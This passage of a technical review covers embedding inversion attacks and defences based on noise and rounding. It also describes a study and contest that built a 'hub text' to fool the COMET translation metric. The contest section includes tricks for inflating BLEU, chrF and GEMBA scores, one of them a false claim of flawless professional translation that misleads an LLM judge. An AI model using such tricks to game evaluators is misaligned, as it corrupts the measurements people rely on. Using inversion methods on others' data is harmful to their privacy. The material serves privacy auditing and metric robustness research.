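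Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran the published models without retraining them. With beam search, they recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the web passages of about 81 tokens, almost the same as the original figures. But with 50 greedy rounds they recovered 59.1%, compared with 40.6% in the original table. The original paper also reports 52.0% for a similar run in its test of feedback. Greedy results evidently vary a lot between runs, so small differences between them mean little.

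The study also showed that a model's performance depends heavily on the text length it trained on. The original 60.9% for short web passages came from a model that Morris and colleagues never released. Seputis and colleagues had to use the model for passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of the short ones. So shorter text is easier only for a model that has learned to handle it. Oddly, the same model recovered 36% of weak passwords, which average 3.5 tokens, and 4% of strong ones. The GTR-base model recovered no passwords. Seputis and colleagues had no firm explanation for either result.

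The replication was less successful on other kinds of text. Its BLEU score was close to the original for short questions (95.1 against 95.5), but much lower for tweets (57.7 against 80.7) and biomedical abstracts (8.6 against 22.8). Logs in the code repository suggest that Morris and colleagues may have used other versions of the model, and some of their test sets had as few as 90 texts. The figures for unfamiliar kinds of text are much less certain than the main result for 32-token passages, which is solid.

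Seputis and colleagues also found that more rounds and a wider beam both helped, and they recommend adding rounds first when time is short. But in their own results, going from 20 to 50 greedy rounds raised exact matches only from 58.2% to 59.1%, and beam search then raised them to 94.0%.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

The test by Elaasar and Lopes on texts of 60 to 80 characters used at most five greedy rounds. These are the percentages of exact matches among the 800 texts of each kind, for two newer commercial encoders and GTR-base:

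| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 | 14.4 |
| mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 | 9.9 |
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 | 9.0 |

These figures don't show that encoders have become safer since 2023, because the attack and the test texts were different. Vec2text had recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, but the figure for the same encoder here is 9.0%.

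The search was much smaller, with five greedy rounds instead of 50 rounds with a beam of eight. The models had made two passes over their training data rather than 100, and that data consisted of web passages of up to 128 tokens. Most texts of 60 to 80 characters are far shorter than that. This mismatch may account for a large part of the gap, given what happened when Seputis and colleagues tried a 128-token model on short passages. Elaasar and Lopes also ignored capitalisation when they counted exact matches, which would have narrowed the gap.

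The omitted layer of GTR-base can't explain the gap, since Zhuang and colleagues did equally well with the layer in place. A more thorough attack on text-embedding-3-small would probably recover more than 47.4% of the health-related instructions, but Elaasar and Lopes did not run one. It would also take longer. Elaasar and Lopes's evaluation took about two seconds per text for GTR-base on one graphics card, while Zhuang and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per passage on a faster card for 50 rounds with a beam of eight.

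### Judging a reconstruction

Exact match is the strictest of the usual measures and the easiest to understand. It treats every error alike, so round 3 of the Nabo Gass example, with one comma missing, counts as a failure, just as random words would. A leak can therefore be serious even when the rate of exact matches is low. Inversion recovered 26% of the clinical notes exactly, but 89% of the names in them.

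BLEU gives credit for partial success, but it does not distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Take a text of 32 words with one wrong word in the middle. The error spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so BLEU is

(31/32 × 29/31 × 27/30 × 25/29)^¼ ≈ 0.92

The score is 92 out of 100 whether the wrong word is "the" or a patient's surname. BLEU also penalizes harmless changes in word order. In one of Elaasar and Lopes's examples, the reconstruction moved "in London" to the end of a sentence about a novel's publication, which lost no information. In another, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults became a different question, about its symptoms and treatment, though much of the wording stayed the same.

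Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are to the encoder, which may not match how alike they are to a reader. The second-round guess for Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.99 but gave the wrong birthplace. Morris and colleagues found that cosine and BLEU rose together in vec2text's output, and that few texts had a high cosine and a low BLEU score, but this need not hold for other methods. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared vec2text with a method that searches for a text with the right embedding. On the encoder GTE-base, the search reached a cosine of 0.96 despite working from embeddings with added noise, but its BLEU score was 1 out of 100, which means its output shared almost no phrases with the original. Vec2text, working from clean embeddings, had a lower cosine (0.92) and a BLEU score of 44.

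The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone searching for a text that a metric overrates has no original to compare it with, so the relevant measure is the cosine with the target, or the metric's score itself. For privacy, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) argues that what matters is whether the reconstruction reveals something confidential. Its reconstructions of company emails from one encoder had a word-overlap score of only 22 out of 100, yet GPT-4 judged that 92% of them leaked information. That test was easy to meet, because leaking any information at all was enough, and even an email's topic might count.

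### Noise as a defence for stored embeddings

Many companies store the embeddings of their documents in a vector database, which finds the documents closest to a query. The database often belongs to an outside provider, which receives only the embeddings. If someone steals the embeddings or the provider misuses them, inversion can turn them back into text. The attacker also needs access to the encoder, which is usually easy to get because so many companies use the same few encoders.

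A simple defence is to add random noise to every embedding before storing it:

f_noisy(x) = f(x) + λε

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. Morris and colleagues used GTR-base to measure how the noise affects search and inversion with ten rounds of correction. NDCG@10 measures how well a search engine ranks relevant documents in its top ten results, and a perfect score is 1.

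| λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With noise of λ = 0.01, search is almost unaffected and inversion largely fails. At 0.1, search collapses as well, as the paper's tables show, although its text says that search survives. The geometry explains why the range of useful noise levels is narrow. For an embedding with 768 entries, the noise vector has a length of about λ√768, which is 0.28 for λ = 0.01 and 2.8 for λ = 0.1. If the embedding has length 1, the cosine between the noisy and clean vectors is about 0.96 at the lower noise level and only about 0.34 at the higher one.

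Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the text collections and also found that λ = 0.01 worked best. That setting does not suit every encoder. Zhuang and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on an encoder that compares texts by the dot product, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. Search got only slightly worse, while BLEU fell from 85.3 to 12.7. If that encoder's vectors are longer, the same noise disturbs them less, so anyone using this defence has to tune λ for their own encoder.

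Because of this tuning, Seputis and colleagues prefer to round each entry of the embedding to one of about 256 levels. In one collection, rounding lowered BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 without changing search quality, but for short questions BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The larger drop is surprising because, if the largest entry is 0.15, rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0006. The noise that lowered Morris and colleagues' score by only eight points typically changed each entry by more, 0.001. Seputis and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings.

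The same objection applies to the 2023 test of noise, because the attackers had trained only on clean embeddings. When Zhuang and colleagues trained vec2text on noisy embeddings, BLEU rose only from 12.7 to 21.0, and they concluded that the defence still worked.

Wang and colleagues found why such training helps so little. They assumed that the attacker can query only the noisy version of the encoder, so the guess's embedding is noisy too. The corrector relies on the difference between the two embeddings, which contains separate noise from each, with a combined length of about √2 × 0.28 = 0.39. For embeddings of length 1, a guess with a cosine of 0.99 to the target is only 0.14 away from it. The noise is nearly three times as large as the error the corrector is supposed to fix, and this ratio grows as the guess improves.

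Their solution is to remove some of the noise first. A denoiser would normally learn from pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but the attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that gives the expected error of a denoiser from noisy vectors alone if the noise is normally distributed and its size σ is known. (For the defence above, σ is λ.) Their denoiser adds a correction r(y) to the noisy vector y, and training minimises

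‖r(y)‖² + 2σ² div r(y)

The first term discourages large corrections. The divergence, div r(y), sums how strongly each entry of the correction responds to a small change in the same entry of y. It is negative when the correction counteracts such changes, so the second term favors a denoiser that cancels small disturbances. An attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. The inverter and the corrector then train on denoised vectors, and the denoiser also cleans the embedding of every guess.

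With GTR-base and noise of 0.01, BLEU was 13.5 for vec2text trained on clean embeddings, 19.2 for vec2text trained on noisy ones and 48.8 with the denoiser. Without noise, BLEU was 62.5. The attack still reached 39.7 when the noise was twice as strong as in training. Real attackers may have an easier task, because many encoders are public and anyone can embed their guesses without noise. Zhang and colleagues assumed such access and found that noise of 0.01 barely affected their search method. However, the method's word overlap was far lower when Wang and colleagues ran it.

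Noise of 0.01 therefore stops an attacker who uses vec2text as published, but not one who prepares for the noise. Zhuang and colleagues also propose multiplying all embeddings by a secret number, −2.6 in their test. This reduced BLEU to 1.1 without affecting search, but an attacker who suspected it could rescale the vectors to their usual length and try both signs. It is safer to protect embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves, as Morris and colleagues advise. Elaasar and Lopes also recommend setting access rights and retention periods for embeddings according to the text they came from.

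The noise experiments also matter for auditing a metric, because a hub embedding found by optimisation, like a noisy embedding, usually belongs to no sentence. With GTR-base, embeddings with noise of 0.01 still had an average cosine of 0.92 with the clean ones, but a corrector trained on clean embeddings failed most of the time. An optimised vector may be even further from any real sentence, in which case no text the corrector generates can fully remove the difference. The last revision may not be the closest, so an auditor should score the candidates from every round and keep the best.

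## Inverting an encoder without training a new model for it

Vec2text needs a new inverter and a new corrector for every encoder, because both learn from that encoder's embeddings. Training the two models took Elaasar and Lopes 32 to 61 hours per encoder on five graphics cards. Before attacking any text, they also had to embed the 8.8 million training passages and the inverter's guess for nearly every passage, which comes to more than 17 million embeddings per encoder.

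Newer methods avoid most of this work by searching with a ready-made language model, by translating the embeddings into a space that already has an inverter, or by doing both. Most of the studies report Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on a mat" share "the", "sat", "on" and "mat", which are four of the six words in each, so the score is 67 out of 100.

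Even unrelated texts share a few common words. When Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025, *ALGEN*) gave their inverter random vectors, its output still had a Rouge-L of 7 on one collection of texts and 12 on another, so a score of 10 is close to chance.

### Searching with an off-the-shelf language model

ZSinvert, the method of Zhang and colleagues, relies on a technique known as adversarial decoding. A language model normally extends a text with the tokens it considers most likely. In adversarial decoding it only proposes tokens, and a separate score decides which proposals survive. For inversion, that score is the cosine between the candidate's embedding and the target. The search goes as follows:

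1. Give the language model an open-ended prompt. For each of the b partial texts kept so far, take the k most likely next tokens.
2. Embed all b × k extended texts and keep the b closest to the target.
3. Repeat until the text is long enough.
4. Ask the language model to paraphrase the best text so far, and run the same search on the paraphrase.
5. Clean up the result with a correction model that works for all encoders.

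The language model keeps the text readable because the search can only choose among tokens that the model rates as likely. Early in the first pass, the search compares a few words with the embedding of a whole sentence, so its first choices are unreliable. The later passes start from a complete draft, which helps the language model propose much better tokens.

This method avoids training a new model but doesn't save queries. With b = 10, k = 10 and a text of 32 tokens, one pass needs about 3,200 embeddings, as many as vec2text's largest search. Each paraphrasing pass needs about 3,200 more.

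ZSinvert recovers topics and facts better than wording, as its reconstructions of company emails showed. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that ZSinvert failed completely on an encoder that merges every four tokens into one vector and then adds noise. It recovered no meaningful wording, even after the researchers collapsed the vectors into a single embedding. They attribute the failure to the merging, but the noise may have contributed. COMET and CLIP output a single vector without noise, so this defence doesn't protect them.

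### A substitute for an encoder that nobody can query

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has stolen embeddings but cannot query the encoder that produced them. It assumes that 8,000 texts have leaked together with their embeddings. The attacker uses these pairs to build a substitute encoder, which is a public encoder followed by a linear layer called an adapter. The attacker can then embed any amount of other text with the substitute and train a decoder on the results.

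Three training terms make the substitute resemble the original:

- The mean squared difference between the two encoders' vectors for the same text.
- The difference between their tables of pairwise cosines, so that texts the original places close together are also close in the substitute.
- A penalty from a second network, which learns to tell the two kinds of embedding apart while the adapter learns to fool it.

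Across three encoders and three collections of text, the method scored between 10 and 22 on Rouge-L, compared with 5 to 15 for a decoder trained only on the leaked pairs. On Wikipedia sentences, 500 pairs gave 6.2 without the substitute and 13.7 with the full method, and 8,000 pairs gave 12.6 and 19.3. With 8,000 pairs, leaving out the second network raised the score slightly, to 19.8.

These scores mean that most of the wording was lost. On clinical notes, Huang and colleagues could still identify attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy.

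### Fitting a linear map from a few known pairs

Huang and colleagues had to train a decoder for each encoder they attacked. ALGEN trains only one decoder, for the attacker's own encoder, and translates other encoders' embeddings into that encoder's space. Chen and colleagues used a small Flan-T5 model as their own encoder and decoder, and trained the decoder on 150,000 sentences in three hours on one graphics card.

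The translation is a matrix W. Suppose the attacker knows b texts and their embeddings from the victim's encoder. These embeddings form the rows of a matrix E_V with b rows and m columns, where m is the victim's embedding size. The attacker embeds the same texts with their own encoder to get E_A, with b rows and n columns. The best W minimises the total squared error,

Σᵢ ‖e_Aⁱ − e_Vⁱ W‖², with i running over the b texts

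Setting the derivative to zero gives E_VᵀE_V W = E_VᵀE_A, and therefore

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

For example, if embeddings have a single entry, and the victim's encoder gives two texts the values 1 and 2 while the attacker's encoder gives them 2 and 5, then W = (1×2 + 2×5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.4. The translated values are 2.4 and 4.8, which miss the true values of 2 and 5 by 0.4 and 0.2. No single factor can match both texts, but 2.4 minimizes the sum of the squared errors. For a new embedding e_V, the attacker passes e_V W to the decoder.

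The inverse in this formula exists only if there are at least as many pairs as entries in the victim's embedding. With fewer, infinitely many matrices fit the known pairs perfectly. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest of these matrices, using a generalised inverse. This matrix ignores any part of a new embedding that lies at right angles to all the known ones. This is a particular concern for a hub embedding, which may point in a direction in which ordinary sentence embeddings barely extend.

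Even so, a few pairs help a lot. One pair gave a Rouge-L of about 10, which is near chance, but 30 pairs gave more than 20. With 1,000 pairs, the scores ranged from 38 for GTR-base to 46 for T5, with two OpenAI encoders at 41. Vec2text trained on the same 1,000 pairs stayed below 18.

More pairs would not help much, because the decoder is now the main limit. It scored only 54 even on embeddings from its own encoder, which need no translation. The translated embeddings were already close to their targets, with average cosines between 0.89 and 0.95. ALGEN also never embeds its output to check it, so it cannot correct mistakes.

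The scores also depend on the kind of text and the decoder's language. When Chen and colleagues tested a decoder on passages from a different web collection than the one it was trained on, Rouge-L fell to between 15 and 22. In another case, an English decoder turned a French description of an organic compound that contains only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". This omits "organic" and "only", and it counts as almost entirely wrong when scored against the French original.

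Adding noise to the embeddings harms ALGEN less than it harms vec2text. With noise of 0.01 on GTR-base, ALGEN's Rouge-L fell only from 37 to 34, probably because ALGEN never calculates a small difference between two noisy vectors. The secret multiplier that Zhuang and colleagues proposed gives no protection if the known pairs come from the same protected database, since W absorbs any constant factor.

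Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAGO*, extended ALGEN to attacks on several languages at once, with only a few pairs in each. They fit a separate matrix Wᵢ for each language i, but tie together the matrices of similar languages. In one version, no entry of two linked matrices may differ by more than a small ε. The other version adds a penalty for differences to the quantity being minimised:

½‖E_A,ᵢ − E_V,ᵢ Wᵢ‖² + (λ/2)‖Wᵢ‖² + η Σⱼ |Wᵢ − Wⱼ|

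The last sum adds up the absolute differences of all entries for every language j linked to i. The term with λ keeps the matrices small, which also solves the missing inverse problem. If η and λ are both 0, each language is fitted separately and the method becomes ALGEN again.

The gain is modest. Yu and colleagues used an English decoder on French embeddings from mT5 and measured these Rouge-L scores:

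| Known pairs | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| LAGO with a limit ε | 10.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| LAGO with a penalty η | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The largest improvement is about two points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same encoder and 1,000 pairs, replacing the English decoder with a French one raised the score for French from 12 to 25. Anyone who can collect text in the right language should therefore train a decoder on it before trying to borrow from related languages.

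All these methods assume that the attacker has known pairs or can make them by querying the encoder. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder may be able to identify it first. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) send queries to a search system over public documents and run the same queries with each candidate encoder. They rule out any candidate that returns a different set of documents. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known model, without any pairs or access to the unknown encoder. An existing inverter for the known model can then decode them. An auditor rarely needs either method, because the encoder inside a published metric is known.

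### Refitting the map during the search

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search like ZSinvert's with a linear map like ALGEN's. It starts with only the target embedding and query access to the victim's encoder. Its map goes from a local encoder's embeddings to the victim's, the opposite direction from ALGEN's, so it can estimate how the victim's encoder would embed a candidate text without querying it.

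At each step, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens. The local encoder embeds the extended texts, and the map translates the results into the victim's space. Only the most promising candidates go to the victim's encoder, and their true embeddings join the data for refitting the map:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

E contains the local embeddings of all texts queried so far, Ẽ contains the victim's embeddings of the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large entries in W. In the earlier example with single entries, λ = 0.1 would change W from 12/5 = 2.4 to 12/5.1 ≈ 2.35. The penalty guarantees that the inverse exists, however few texts there are.

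Each candidate's score then combines how likely the language model finds it with how close its estimated embedding is to the target:

score = Z(language model's logit) + conf × Z(cosine with the target)

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and Z rescales each quantity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the candidates. The weight conf is the average cosine similarity between the map's estimates and the true embeddings for the texts just queried. The map therefore has little influence on the search while its estimates are poor, and more as they improve. The ten best texts continue to the next step.

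The first step uses 150 queries. After that, the allowance starts from 50 and is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. If each of the ten texts has its own allowance, the total is about 150 + 10 × 50 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) ≈ 2,150, close to the average of 2,180 that Kim and colleagues report. Vec2text used 3,144 in their test. Zero2Text also sent only a sixth as many tokens, because most of its queries are short texts from the early steps.

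On web passages, Zero2Text had Rouge-L scores between 19 and 26 for four encoders, with cosine similarities between 0.66 and 0.75. In the same test, ALGEN scored 14 to 16 and vec2text 8 to 9. A stronger local encoder raised Zero2Text's scores to between 24 and 29. One original passage described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction got the name and purpose right but added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

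Kim and colleagues trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs instead of millions, so their comparison shows that it needs a lot of data, but not that Zero2Text is more accurate than a properly trained inverter. With full training, vec2text recovered 61% of short web passages exactly from an older OpenAI encoder's embeddings. The comparison with ALGEN is fairer, because both methods had little data and faced an unfamiliar kind of text. Refitting the map for each target seems to help. On medical abstracts embedded with two OpenAI encoders, the translated embedding of the correct text had a cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.61 with the target, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for ALGEN's fixed map.

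### Filling in all positions at once

The methods described so far write text from left to right. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead starts with 32 masked positions and predicts all their tokens in parallel. The network refines its predictions over eight passes, so a token near the start can still change in response to one near the end. The target embedding enters through the normalisation layers, where it sets how much the network scales and shifts its internal values.

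This method makes no queries during inversion, but it requires training a new model for each encoder. Xiao trained networks of about 78 million weights on 2 million texts each. Using the same design for every encoder saves engineering work.

The best of four trained networks got 81.3% of tokens right, and the other three got between 75.2% and 78.5%. The reported cosine is 0.87. In a post about the work, Xiao lists these accuracies with the training settings but doesn't say whether they were measured on texts kept out of training, so they may overstate accuracy on new texts. Token accuracy is also more lenient than exact match, since a 32-token text with six wrong tokens still scores 81%. The network gets no feedback on how far its guess is from the target, so it can't correct itself as vec2text does.

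### Choosing a method for a metric's encoder

The accuracy figures below come from different texts and use different measures, so they give only a rough ranking. For vec2text, the training time is from Elaasar and Lopes, but the accuracy is from Morris and colleagues, who trained it for longer.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Training | Queries per text | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
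| Vec2text | Queries | 32–61 hours on five graphics cards for each encoder | Up to 3,200 | 92% exact on 32-token passages |
| ZSinvert | Queries | One corrector for all encoders | b × k per token in each pass | Word overlap of 22 on emails |
| Substitute encoder | 8,000 known pairs | Adapter and decoder for each encoder | None | Rouge-L 10–22 |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 known pairs | One decoder, 3 hours on one card | None | Rouge-L 38–46, or 15–22 on unfamiliar text |
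| LAGO | 10–1,000 known pairs per language | As for ALGEN, plus a few minutes | None | Rouge-L 10–12 on French with an English decoder |
| Zero2Text | Queries | None | 2,180 on average | Rouge-L 19–26 |
| Masked diffusion | Embeddings of 2 million texts | A new model for each encoder | None | 75–81% of tokens correct |

None of these experiments on methods that avoid training a new inverter used a quality metric's encoder. Deguchi and colleagues trained an inverter for each encoder they attacked, so anyone auditing a metric has to choose among the methods based on how they work.

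An auditor can usually download the metric and run its encoder locally, which allows many queries. ZSinvert's search is then the most natural candidate, because it measures every proposal against the target and does not assume that the target came from a real sentence. Adversarial decoding also works with other scores, so the auditor could rank the proposals by the metric's own score and skip the hub embedding. Zero2Text's main advantage, estimating embeddings to save queries, matters little here. As published, it also restricts the language model to ASCII characters, which rules out Japanese and German umlauts.

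ALGEN would need little data or training to produce a first draft, particularly for CLIP, whose 512-number embeddings require only a little over 500 known captions to determine the map. But its map and decoder learn only from ordinary text, and it cannot detect when they fail on an optimised vector. If the auditor will attack an encoder repeatedly, it may still be worth spending days training vec2text, since no method that requires less training has matched its accuracy on real sentences.

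## Searching for a translation that COMET overrates

The attack on COMET combines an inversion model with two searches, one over vectors and one over texts. Deguchi and colleagues first developed it for a contest at a Japanese workshop in March 2025, where teams tried to raise their scores on automatic metrics without improving the text.

### A contest for fooling metrics

The contest was a shared task, meaning that all teams worked on the same data. Sudoh, Komachi and colleagues (2025) organised the workshop and reported on it in *NLP2025 Workshop*. One track covered translation metrics and another covered grammar correction metrics. According to slides by ehiMetrick, a team from Ehime University, the aim was to make people wonder why such odd methods produce high scores.

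The translation track used about a thousand English texts with Japanese references from WMT'24, the 2024 edition of an annual evaluation campaign for machine translation. Members of the Ehime team, Morioka (森岡), Sugiyama (杉山) and colleagues (2025), in *NLP2025SharedTask翻訳部門*, took translations by the language model GPT-4o and made them worse in ways that raised a score:

| Metric | Change to the translations | Before | After |
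|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Add seven full stops to the end of short translations | 23.87 | 24.10 |
| chrF | Put two translations of the same text end to end | 35.58 | 36.69 |
| GEMBA | Add a note that a professional translator did the work without errors | −3.30 | −1.12 |

Each change exploits how one metric works. The full stops raise BLEU because they reduce its penalty for short translations by more than they lower its score for matching words. Joining two translations raises chrF because the result contains more of the reference's character sequences, and this gain outweighs the penalty for the extra text. GEMBA has a language model list a translation's errors and deducts points for each, so a perfect translation scores 0. The model listed fewer errors when the note was added.

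None of these tricks worked on COMET. It gave the plain GPT-4o translations 87.3 out of 100, the highest score of the 17 systems in the contest. Untranslated copies of the English source came last, with 52.4. XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, overrated the copies, giving them 72.3 and real translations by the multilingual model mBART only 56.2.

The idea of a hub text came from work on search engines. In the talk *単一のhubテキストがCLIPを壊す* ("A single hub text breaks CLIP"), Deguchi (2026) recalls building vector databases in which certain items kept appearing near the top of the results, whatever the query. If someone could construct such a text for COMET, a translation system could output it for every source sentence and still score well. Deguchi's team won the contest's award for the best hack and then extended the work with further experiments. The study appeared at EACL, a European conference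 on computational linguistics, in March 2026 as *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*.

### The objective

The search is for the text with the highest total score:

h* = argmax over all texts h of Σᵢ COMET(source i, h, reference i)

The text h has no index because it must be the same for every source-reference pair. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives the average score without changing which text is best.

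A text can have a high average score and still score low on some pairs. A text that scores 90 on half the pairs and 60 on the other half averages 75, so the search ranks it above one that scores 74 on every pair. The spread of the scores therefore matters as well as the average.

Deguchi and colleagues ran a separate search for each target language. They searched on tuning sets from WMT'23, which had 2,074 pairs for English–Japanese and 557 for English–German, and judged the results on test sets from WMT'24, which had 997 pairs for each language.

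### Finding the best vector

The first step ignores text altogether and treats the translation's embedding as a list of numbers that can take any value:

v* = argmax over all vectors v of Σᵢ g(sᵢ, v, rᵢ)

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th source and reference, and g is the part of COMET that turns three embeddings into a score. The encoder computes all the sᵢ and rᵢ once. Gradient ascent then adjusts v to raise the average score, while COMET's weights stay fixed. This needs white-box access to the feed-forward network inside g, but no gradients from the encoder.

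The search starts from the average of all the reference embeddings in the tuning set. This is sensible because the reference affects the score far more than the source does. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) measured both effects for XCOMET-XXL, a large version of XCOMET, on 6,902 examples from 14 translation directions. Replacing the source with an unsuitable one lowered the score by 0.042 on average (the maximum score is 1), and replacing the reference lowered it by ten times as much. The reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of the examples.

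That result describes how the scores of existing translations respond. It doesn't rule out a single vector that suits thousands of different references, because Deguchi and colleagues could choose any vector. On the WMT'24 pairs, which they hadn't used in the search, their hub embedding for Japanese averaged 91.1 and the one for German 97.1. The German scores had a standard deviation of only 1.5, so the vector got a nearly perfect score almost regardless of the source and the reference.

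The way COMET builds its input may help explain this. In the 2020 design, one part of that input is the translation's embedding h on its own, so the network can learn to reward some property of h directly. As a toy example, suppose that embeddings have one entry and the score is

0.5 + 0.3h − 0.2|h − r|

A translation that matches the reference exactly has h = r, and scores 0.8 when r = 1 and 0.2 when r = −1. A vector with h = 3 beats it in both cases, scoring 1.0 and 0.6, because the direct reward for a large h outweighs the penalty for differing from the reference. The real network is far more complicated, but it can also score vectors unlike its training data above an exact match.

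The search ran for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser, AdamW, usually changes each entry of the embedding by no more than about the learning rate per step, so no entry is likely to have moved more than about 0.1 from the average reference embedding. An auditor who repeats the search can judge whether that is far by comparing each entry's shift with its spread across the reference embeddings.

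### Turning the vector into a sentence

A translation system can only output text, so the next step is to turn each hub embedding back into text. The inverter does this in a single pass, without a corrector. Deguchi and colleagues sampled 1,024 texts from it for each hub embedding, scored each text on the tuning set and kept the best.

They ranked the samples by COMET score rather than by the inverter's probability or by distance from the hub embedding. This is the right choice for an attack, because a text further from the hub embedding may still score higher. It also takes little compute, since scoring 1,024 texts on 2,074 pairs requires about 2.1 million scores.

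The winning Japanese text is a grammatical sentence about someone who had wondered what features something called "Za Baraa" had and found that it did not defy expectations. The sentence has no connection with the test texts, yet its COMET score on them averaged 61.3, compared with 46.6 for the German text.

### Improving the text one token at a time

Local search then raises the score by replacing tokens:

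1. Go to the first token of the text.
2. Put every token of the vocabulary in its place, embed each resulting text and compute its average score on the tuning set.
3. Keep the token that gives the highest average, which may be the one already there, and go to the next position.
4. After the last position, return to the first. Stop when a whole pass changes nothing.

The score can never fall, but the search may stop before it reaches the best text. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the four possible texts score 60 (AA), 55 (AB), 58 (BA) and 80 (BB). Starting from AA, the search stops immediately, because changing either token alone lowers the score. Starting from AB, it changes the first token and reaches BB. The outcome thus depends on the starting text, including its length, since this search can't insert or delete tokens.

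Trying every token requires a lot of computation. The vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, so for Japanese each position requires

250,000 × 2,074 ≈ 519 million scores

On eight GPUs this took 44 seconds, or about 12 million scores a second. The search made 140 replacements, which take at least 1 hour and 43 minutes at 44 seconds each. Positions where no token improves the score take just as long, and the final pass consists entirely of them. With the smaller German tuning set, each position needs only about 139 million scores.

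The speed comes from separating the encoder from the rest of COMET. The encoder is a large network, but it runs only once for each of the 250,000 candidate texts, because the embeddings of the sources and references are already stored. A small feed-forward network then computes the scores from the embeddings. An attacker without access to the embeddings, who could only submit complete triples to a scoring service that encoded all three texts every time, would need about 1.6 billion encoder runs for the same position, and would therefore need a much more efficient search.

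The search ignores readability. The final Japanese hub text begins with the Czech word "podnikání" (business), followed by stray symbols and a fragment of Chinese. It continues with a readable stretch of Japanese about whether to provide a strong message every time, followed by more isolated characters. For the source "It's a year of transition for me", this text scored 89.6 on COMET and 3.8 on chrF. For a sentence about new ones covering an area just fine, it scored 91.7 on COMET and 4.8 on chrF. Both COMET scores are well above the text's average.

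### Results on the test sets

The baseline is M2M100, a translation model with 418 million weights that translated each source sentence individually. These are the average scores on WMT'24, with the standard deviation of the COMET scores across test cases:

| Output | Japanese: COMET | Japanese: chrF | German: COMET | German: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 ± 15.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 ± 16.7 | 46.6 |
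| Hub embedding (no text) | 91.1 ± 4.8 | – | 97.1 ± 1.5 | – |
| Sentence from the inverter | 61.3 ± 7.8 | 4.2 | 46.6 ± 5.0 | 16.3 |
| Hub text after local search | 79.1 ± 6.9 | 2.7 | 67.8 ± 6.6 | 12.6 |

The final hub text beats M2M100 by 7.7 points for Japanese and by 1.8 for German. Even the small German lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 if the sentences are independent.

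The hub text's higher average does not mean that it outscores M2M100 on most sentences. M2M100's scores vary far more, and a translation one standard deviation above its German average scores 82.7, well above the hub text's usual score. A minority of very bad translations could pull M2M100's average below the hub text's even if its typical translation scored higher. The averages and standard deviations alone don't show which one scores higher on most sentences, particularly for German.

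Local search raised COMET and lowered chrF in both languages. The German hub text still has a chrF of 12.6, but that doesn't mean it translates anything, because German sentences share many short letter sequences whatever they are about. Unrelated Japanese sentences overlap less because Japanese uses thousands of different characters.

The hub text also outscored M2M100 on new data. For Japanese, the hub text scored 83.1 on the tuning set and 79.1 on the test set. M2M100 fell further, from 78.6 to 71.4, although nobody had tuned it on either set. The drop therefore probably reflects differences between the two years' texts more than overfitting, which would have lowered only the hub text's score. For German, the hub text went from 68.4 to 67.8, while M2M100 stayed at 66.0.

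Deguchi and colleagues also tested translation in the opposite directions, with 1,992 Japanese–English and 549 German–English pairs from WMT'23, and report that the hub text generalises to them. The hub text is mostly Japanese characters and plainly not an English translation, so this result points to a weakness in COMET itself as well as a successful search. The wrong language may lower the score only slightly because COMET's encoder is multilingual. All of these pairs come from the same year's campaign as the tuning sets, so they may resemble those sets in subject and style.

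### Why the score falls between the vector and the sentence

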